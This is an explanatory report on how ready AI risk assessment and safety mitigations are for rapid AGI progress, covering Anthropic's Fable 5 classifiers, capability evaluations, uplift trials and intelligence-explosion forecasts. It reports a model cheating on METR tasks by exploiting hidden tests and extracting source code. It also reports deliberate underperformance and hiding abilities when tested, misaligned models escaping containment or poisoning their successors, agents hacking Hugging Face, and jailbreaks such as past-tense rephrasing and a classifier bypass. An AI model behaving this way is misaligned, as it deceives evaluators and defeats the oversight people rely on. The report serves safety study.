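# Readiness of technical mitigations and risk assessment methods for rapid AGI development

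## What readiness means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are trying to build it. If they succeed within a few years, they will have to assess and reduce the dangers of their systems with whatever methods they have by then. Readiness means whether those methods would be good enough.

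Definitions of AGI differ in what they require. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's published safety plan, focuses on "Exceptional AGI", which it defines as a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The researcher Tom Davidson's definition requires AGI to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, and to cost no more than the human would. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than its skills. Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast its arrival, uses the term for AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A very capable system that was too expensive to use widely might meet DeepMind's definition without having that kind of impact.

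Risk assessment examines what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. A mitigation is a technical measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. With most technologies, engineers can release a product in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it, a strategy that Shah and colleagues call "observe and mitigate". This avoids unnecessary precautions against dangers that never appear, but it doesn't work for harms so severe that they must not happen even once. Shah and colleagues draw a comparison with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had to rule out by calculation, before any test, that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere. Developers of AGI would likewise have to prepare for severe harms while there is still little evidence about them, and some of their preparations will turn out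 to be unnecessary or wrong.

Methods that suit present models may not suit much stronger models that arrive soon. The simplest argument for a model's safety is that it is too weak to do serious harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues thought this argument appropriate for the models of early 2025, but added that it might soon stop applying. Human review also gets harder as models improve, since a person can judge a summary of a short article but can hardly judge a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Automated monitoring may instead improve, because a better model can also make a better monitor. Readiness for stronger models therefore has to be assessed separately for each method.

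### From a test to a decision

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes risk management as a repeating cycle in which developers identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, and mitigate them, within a framework of rules and responsibilities. For a single model, developers follow six steps: test what the model can do, check whether the tests are reliable, estimate the risk, apply mitigations, verify that the mitigations work, and decide what to do with the model. Each step uses the results of the previous one, so an early error can affect the final decision.

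Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, went round this cycle in 2026 with a model that could help with cyberattacks.

Testers start with an AI model and a threat model, which describes how someone might use the AI model to do harm. For a cyberattack, the threat model would cover reconnaissance, finding a software flaw, exploiting it, and moving from one machine to the next. Testers turn these stages into tasks and score the AI model on them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed "a striking leap" over its predecessor on many benchmarks. The company released it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

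The scores then need checking, along with the record of how the testers got them. The model may have lacked tools that a real attacker would supply, performed below its ability on purpose, or found a shortcut that made it look more able than it was. This check gives a corrected estimate of the model's ability, or at least a warning about how far to trust the scores. Deliberate underperformance is less of a worry when a model finds and exploits real flaws, because it cannot fake a working attack on software that the testers have set up properly.

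To estimate the risk from a model's abilities, assessors must also consider who would want to use them and what those people could already do without the model. The difference the model makes to what they can do is called uplift. Anthropic judged that models of the Mythos class pose "a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors" because they make attacks easier and cheaper, and it expected people who could profit from attacks to try hard to get around any safeguards. This assessment was qualitative, and the company had to base its choice of mitigations on it.

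Anthropic released the model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect likely misuse. When a classifier fires, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of the main model. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, and they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only vetted defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

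To verify the safeguards, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack them. In over 1,000 hours of testing, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. One outside partner tried harmful single requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief first look. Anthropic also ran automated attacks, though mostly on simple tasks that it described as unrepresentative of real use. These results are decent evidence that the safeguards were hard to break, but weaker evidence that they would withstand an attacker with months to try. After these tests, the company decided to release both versions on 9 June 2026.

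The decision lasted three days, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what followed. Researchers at Amazon had found a bypass that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody. It then tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. By its account, the bypass therefore gave nobody a new ability. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

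Much of the trouble came from estimating the risk. There was no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, so a finding that Anthropic considered minor could still lead to its best models being taken off the market. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it.

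### Four kinds of risk

In the Fable case, the danger came from the user. Shah and colleagues sort risks into four kinds by where the danger comes from, because the remedy depends on the source.

- **Misuse**: a user deliberately gets the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. A hacker who uses a model to attack critical infrastructure is their example.
- **Misalignment**: the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. It might give confident answers that survive human scrutiny although it has the information that they are false.
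- **Mistakes**: the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks**: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to any single one of them would have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly, to include a bias that training has made instinctive and cases where training has taught a model that a harmful action is good. Many writers use "misalignment" more loosely, for any model that pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. The kinds of risk can also overlap. A misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it copy its parameters out of the company, and defending against that would take measures from both lists.

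DeepMind's plan covers only misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because they involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering (testing, staged release, keeping AI away from decisions with extreme stakes) should work about as well as it does for human mistakes. It leaves out structural risks because they mostly call for new norms and institutions, which a single developer cannot supply. That is a sensible division of labour for one company, but a developer could carry out the whole plan and leave part of the danger unaddressed. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that if only one company protects its models against misuse, an attacker can go to another.

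### Mitigations for an unknown date

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, and Shah and colleagues do not try to settle which is right. They find it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030, and conclude that a developer needs an "anytime" approach, made up of mitigations that engineers can quickly add to the way they already build models. They therefore accept more makeshift methods with "rough edges", and leave out some slower lines of research, such as mathematical proofs about software or a basic science of how neural networks learn, which might give stronger guarantees but might not be ready in time. If AGI turned out to be thirty years away, this choice would look like a poor allocation of effort for the field as a whole, and they recommend that others invest in the slower work.

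The approach also assumes approximate continuity, meaning that AI abilities will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs, chiefly computing power and research effort, grow fairly gradually. If so, developers can test their safeguards on each new model and find the flaws before the next one arrives. But progress that is gradual relative to inputs can still be fast in calendar time. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems will take over much of AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Progress could then pass through every intermediate stage, as the assumption requires, but leave people only a few weeks at each. They propose giving AI more of the safety work as well, which helps only if people can check what it produces.

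### The verdict of February 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest assessment of where the methods stand. It was published in February 2026 and draws on evidence from before December 2025. Over 100 experts contributed, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues find that AI systems are generally becoming more reliable and secure, and that attacks on safeguards have become harder. They also find that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable, that risk management is still at an early stage, and that it is hard to predict whether safeguards will protect against more capable systems. The answers to the two questions above are therefore "partly" for present models and "unknown" for stronger ones.

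Their doubts centre on what they call the evaluation gap, meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. They give three causes. First, many tests fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure, for instance because a model can use a shortcut to pick the right option in a multiple-choice question. Second, even a sound test may miss what happens with real users. In one study, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the original models, while their benchmark scores stayed close to the originals'. Third, testers cannot foresee every way a model can fail. For example, people have got past safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Test scores often overstate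 how useful a model will be in practice, but they can also understate its risk, because a model that can tell a test from real use may hide a dangerous ability.

This verdict quickly became dated. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to escape human control. Four months later, Anthropic relayed a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 had finished in one day a change to a 50-million-line codebase that would have taken a whole team over two months by hand. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first describes reliable performance and the second a single success, but the gap between them is very large. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Fable 5.1, rated the risk of catastrophic harm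 from misalignment "low", up from the company's earlier "very low". Incidents during its cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which 40 experts produced for the United Nations in July 2026, is blunter. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, added in a press release (United Nations, 2026) that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. Bengio also chaired the February report, so the two reports are not wholly independent. The lack of a guarantee is compatible with a fairly low risk, but it is a reason to examine what each method can and cannot do.

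### Three tests

A method for assessing or reducing risk is ready for rapid progress towards AGI if it passes three tests:

1. Does it work now, on the models that exist?
2. Is there evidence that it will work on stronger models?
3. Can people carry it out in the time available?

Anthropic's classifiers work well on current models, though they block some harmless work. For Fable 5.1, which has greater cyber abilities, Anthropic kept a wide margin of caution and found no jailbreak of critical severity, with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. That is encouraging for the next model or two, but it is little evidence about a system that outperforms nearly every human expert. It is none about a system that works against its own safeguards, because the classifiers are designed to catch dangerous requests from users.

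Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5 and announced the next version ten weeks later in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A six-month assessment of Fable 5 would have appeared when two newer versions were already in use. Work on the classifiers kept pace with these releases. Anthropic repaired the June bypass in under three weeks, but Fable 5 was out of service during the repair. It had prepared the original safeguards while keeping Mythos Preview from the public, and doubled the staff working on them in the last month before launch. Some of the time for this work therefore came from holding back a finished model. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

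## How quickly capabilities grow and how long safety work takes

Anthropic's releases of June, September and November 2026 came ten to twelve weeks apart. Whether safety work can keep up depends on how long releases stay that frequent, how much each one improves capabilities, and how many remain before AI can do the work of the best human experts. Forecasts of when AI will reach that level range from 2027 to well past 2050.

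### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over its own development within about two years. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

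METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On an index that combines many benchmarks, growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was more confident that the cause is not faster growth in the computing power used for training (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building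 AI*, 2026).

Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November, so they revised their dates. Outsiders can't check the measurement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

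The group estimated its dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, gives July or September 2027. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Two other extrapolations do not depend on METR. One uses the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated and gives late 2027, and the other uses self-reported productivity gains and gives mid-2028. Both rely on figures that people in the industry supplied about their own work, and Lifland and colleagues warn that self-reports may be too optimistic. They also published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors.

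Forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The forecasts also change a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. A developer that planned around any one of these dates would have had to revise its plan twice in a year.

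*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, reports much later dates from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting. The paper defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters said 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039.

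Different definitions explain only part of the gap. A Superhuman AI Researcher need only excel at AI research, so it could exist for some time before AI outperformed all accountants and lawyers. But the AI Futures Project's other milestone, AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, requires more skill than the panel's AGI, and the group still gives it a substantial chance before 2028.

The institute polled its panel between 20 April and 11 May, before most of the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts. One of the panel's short-range forecasts was nearly reached while the survey was still open. It concerned METR's "time horizon", which rates a model by the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. The median expert expected the best model of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours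 when the survey began. On 8 May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. The panel's predicted dates are now old evidence about a fast-moving subject, although a short-range error like this does not refute a forecast for 2050, which depends on many occupations besides programming.

People inside the companies expect something in between. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance or better that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Both companies benefit if people believe their products will soon become much more powerful, but they also see internal results that the panel did not.

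### How AI research could speed itself up

The early dates depend on a feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) explains how it would work. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published the paper on 28 September. Its authors include Clark, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

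AI systems first take over a growing range of research tasks, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. If AI reached expert level at about today's running costs, one company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions. This workforce then looks for better algorithms, training data and code. These improvements make the next AI system more capable and cheaper to run, so the same computers can run a larger and better workforce, and the cycle repeats. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can use better software almost at once. The cycle could therefore continue through software improvements alone, and Anthropic has found that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in capability.

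Good ideas also get harder to find, which slows progress. Chan and colleagues express the balance between this effect and growing research effort as r, the "returns to research effort". Roughly, r is how many times the efficiency of software doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, a doubling in efficiency also doubles the workforce. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a steady rate. Progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates for as long as r is above 1. Estimates from three subfields of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r held at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks, so ten weeks between releases would contain two years' worth.

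Those conditions may well fail, because researchers need computing power for experiments and adding more researchers may not make up for a shortage of it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with two models and got opposite answers. In their baseline model, research labour can substitute for computing power. In a version that accounts for the size of the newest AI models, the two are complements, so a shortage of computing power would hold back even a vast workforce. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) adds that some of the best ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, pay off only at large scale, so automated researchers with small budgets for experiments might never notice them.

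Training data could also run short, particularly in fields such as biology, where getting results from the physical world is slow. Some tasks may resist automation and delay the rest. A large training run can take three months or more, regardless of the researchers' skill. Companies can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. Anthropic's ten-week interval between releases is already shorter than a three-month run, which implies overlapping runs or repeated improvement of one model.

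Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated the loop with computing power and human labour held fixed, and found self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of runs. The outcome depended most on how fast AI becomes cheaper to run, which was also the most uncertain input. Overall, the theory doesn't justify confidence either way about whether the loop will take off.

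The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research has partly started. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) explain in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that this means Claude can do most of a given task from a general instruction while people still supervise. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

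### The case for slower change

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes disagreement over whether AI-assisted research is the start of a loop in which AI improves AI. Some observers think it looks like one, while others liken it to earlier programming aids, such as modern programming languages, which made people faster without setting off an explosion in capabilities.

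*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest statement of the sceptical view. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so the label doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They argue that improving AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products each take their own time, and that adoption is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. Factory owners needed decades to get much out of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to find and correct failures.

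This is a good reason to doubt that a model which is dangerous in principle will be running hospitals and power grids a few months later, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress in AI research. An AI company can adopt its own model without building a factory, getting a regulator's approval or persuading anyone. Anthropic went from 1% to 26% in five months.

A better objection is that most tests of research ability use tasks with answers that a computer can check. Training works well on such tasks, but research also involves much other work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, tried to cover more of that work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks.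 In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, welcomed the broader tests and called for much more work of this kind. The failure at designing evaluations suggests that automated research still lacks judgment, and it means that one of the slower parts of safety work cannot yet be handed to AI.

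### How long the safety steps take

Some safety work is quick. Anthropic repaired the June bypass of Fable 5 in under three weeks. It already had a working system of classifiers, knew exactly what the fault was, and could test the repair automatically.

Outside review takes longer. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, four weeks after the date of the version it reviewed. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. On 8 May, METR (2026) published a review of the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. By then Anthropic had announced the stronger Mythos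 Preview. The criticism was sound, and METR measured such an acceleration in the autumn, but the criticism came too late to affect decisions about the February models.

Trials with human participants are slower still. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025 to test whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, and published the results in February 2026. Such trials can't be shortened much, because participants need time to grow cells and repeat failed experiments.

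New evaluations also take time to build, and even good ones become less useful as models improve. METR published its first time-horizon results in March 2025, a revised version in January 2026 and the broader update in November, at intervals of about ten months. Much of the work is timing people on the tasks, which takes longer because more capable models have to be tested on longer tasks. For the longest tasks in the November update, METR used estimates of how long people would need.

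### An illustrative calculation

If a measure of capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a piece of safety work that takes L months. Over six months of work, the measure grows by a factor of about 2.8 if it doubles every four months, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every two. METR's original time-horizon plot showed a doubling time of four months, according to Newsroom America, and two months represents twice that pace. The table applies the formula to the durations above.

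| Safety work | Time taken | Growth if d = 4 | Growth if d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the Fable 5 bypass | under 3 weeks | up to 1.1 times | up to 1.3 times |
| METR's review of the sabotage report | 4 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| METR's study of acceleration | 11 weeks | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| Biology trial, from start to published results | about 8 months | 4 times | 16 times |
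| Interval between METR's time-horizon versions | about 10 months | 5.7 times | 32 times |

These capability measures do not estimate danger, and a doubled score does not mean the danger has doubled. A model that can complete an eight-hour programming task instead of a four-hour one may be no more useful to someone trying to grow a virus, who still needs a laboratory and practical skills. But a small improvement may let a model complete the one stage of a cyberattack it could not manage before, which would raise the danger far more than the score.

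The formula also treats growth as smooth, but users get new models at intervals, so an assessment stays up to date until the next release. Old work keeps some of its value after that, because a classifier built for one model can often be adapted to the next, and a trial on last year's models provides a baseline for this year's.

Finally, L can shrink as well as d. If AI halved both, a six-month job at a four-month doubling time would become a three-month job at a two-month doubling time, and the factor would stay at 2.8. Safety work falls further behind only if AI speeds up capabilities more than it speeds up safety work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) suggests that technical safety research, a company's own deliberation and society's response may all fall behind. Chan and colleagues expect the relative speedup to vary by field. In cybersecurity, attack and defence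 are both mostly digital, so AI might speed them up about equally. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

### Risk before release

All these comparisons measure the time until a public release. That is the right deadline for preventing misuse by customers, who only get access then, but it is too late for other risks. AI companies first use new models internally, often for the research that leads to the next model. A misaligned model could do harm during that period, and Chan and colleagues mention that it could "poison" the development of its successors or escape from its containment. The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in 2026 were internal. Internal tests may also run with some safeguards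 switched off.

Suppose a company finishes training a model, starts an eleven-week assessment that day, and delays release until the assessment is done. If its researchers also start using the model that day, it will have worked on the company's code and experiments for eleven weeks before anyone knows the results. Delaying release ensures that the public gets a fully assessed model, but it doesn't prevent this internal use. To have the results before internal use begins, the company would have to test earlier versions during training or leave the finished model idle while competitors use theirs.

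Outsiders have even less time because they may not know that the model exists. Chan and colleagues point out that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing, and that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover this use of AI or do not specify what companies must report. An outside assessor without special access can start work on a new model only after the company discloses it, and by then the model may already have helped build the next one.

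## Testing for dangerous capabilities

An assessor who gets access to a new model usually begins with capability evaluations, which test what the model can do at its best. The three main methods are asking the model questions, giving it tools and a task to carry out, and running a randomised trial that compares people with and without AI help. Question sets are quick and cheap, but their results are only loosely connected to real harm. Trial results are much more closely connected to it, but a trial can take most of a year.

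### Questions

Specialists build a question set by writing hard problems in a field such as virology and fixing the correct answers or a marking scheme. Testers put the questions to the model and compare its score with human experts' scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Experts score 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models overtook the experts in biology in 2024 and have since beaten them by up to 60%.

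The institute also asks models to write longer answers, such as step-by-step laboratory protocols. AI graders score each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means an essential part is missing. To validate the scores, the institute checked some of the protocols in a laboratory. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

Testers can easily repeat written tests on every new model. But a good answer about how to run an experiment doesn't show whether a beginner could follow it and make the experiment work.

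### Tasks with tools

In an agent task, the model has to use a computer and other tools to achieve a goal. A typical cybersecurity task asks it to break into a practice system and retrieve a secret string of characters. The model works through a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to the tools and returns the results. The UK AI Security Institute also uses agent tasks to study loss of control. On its tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

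METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how such a test is run. Staff first connect to the model and learn how it behaves. They try out scaffolds on a small practice set of tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they run the model six independent times on every task in a separate, larger set, for about 1,000 runs in total. Each run has a limit on time and on how much text the model may process. Software and human reviewers search the results for cheating and correct the scores. The runs should in theory take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks and some tasks turn out to be faulty, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

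Cheating can make a test result hard to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes credits the model with software skills it didn't show, but counting them as failures may underrate it, since it might have solved the task honestly if it had found no way to cheat. The model's ability to find exploits is also worth recording because it is relevant to the risk of cyberattacks.

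### Trials with people

Uplift is the difference that AI makes to what a person can achieve. Questions and agent tasks don't measure it directly, so researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give everyone the same tasks and compare the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except their access to AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which Active Site ran over eight weeks in summer 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked by themselves in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction, on five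 tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked requests should have had little effect on the result.

Only 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. The designers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

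The partial results somewhat favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks after the trial put the AI group's success rate on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice had little chance of noticing these errors.

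The effect is much larger on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, and another 47, who had scientific training and could program, typically did one task each.

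The UK AI Security Institute got a similar result for written plans. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI, which is 2.7 times as high.

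The models of mid-2025 helped novices a great deal with planning and apparently much less with laboratory work, although the evidence on laboratory work comes from very few successes. Active Site's participants started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only in the seventh week. By December 2026, most of these models were about a year and a half old. Hong and colleagues also warn against reading their result as a worst-case estimate of what the best models could do.

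A different problem with trials of AI research is that people no longer want to work without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February explains how this made the results of its trial with software developers unreliable. An earlier round found that early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down. In the follow-up, some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the data probably understated the benefit. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how long each task had taken.

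METR has since tried comparing one model with another. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 reached in about 4.4 hours the level that the others reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This design avoids the reluctance problem and uses recent models, but it measures only how much more the newer model helps than the older one. A trial of biological misuse still needs a group without AI, because it has to measure how much AI helps people who already have the internet.

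### The time horizon

Most benchmarks can only compare models of roughly similar ability, because weak models all score near zero on a test that challenges a strong one. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to put very different models on one scale. METR rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

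For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. In symbols,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log h − log t)))

where p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half.

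Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and b is 0.8, a value chosen for illustration. For a two-hour task, log 12 − log 2 is 1.79, using natural logarithms. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1.43, which makes p 0.81, so the model should succeed at about four in five two-hour tasks. For a 48-hour task, p is 0.25.

Twelve hours is roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. With b held at 0.8, the formula gives these chances of success:

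| Task length for a person | Horizon 5.3 hours | Horizon 12 hours | Horizon 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 69% | 81% | 94% |
| 12 hours | 34% | 50% | 80% |
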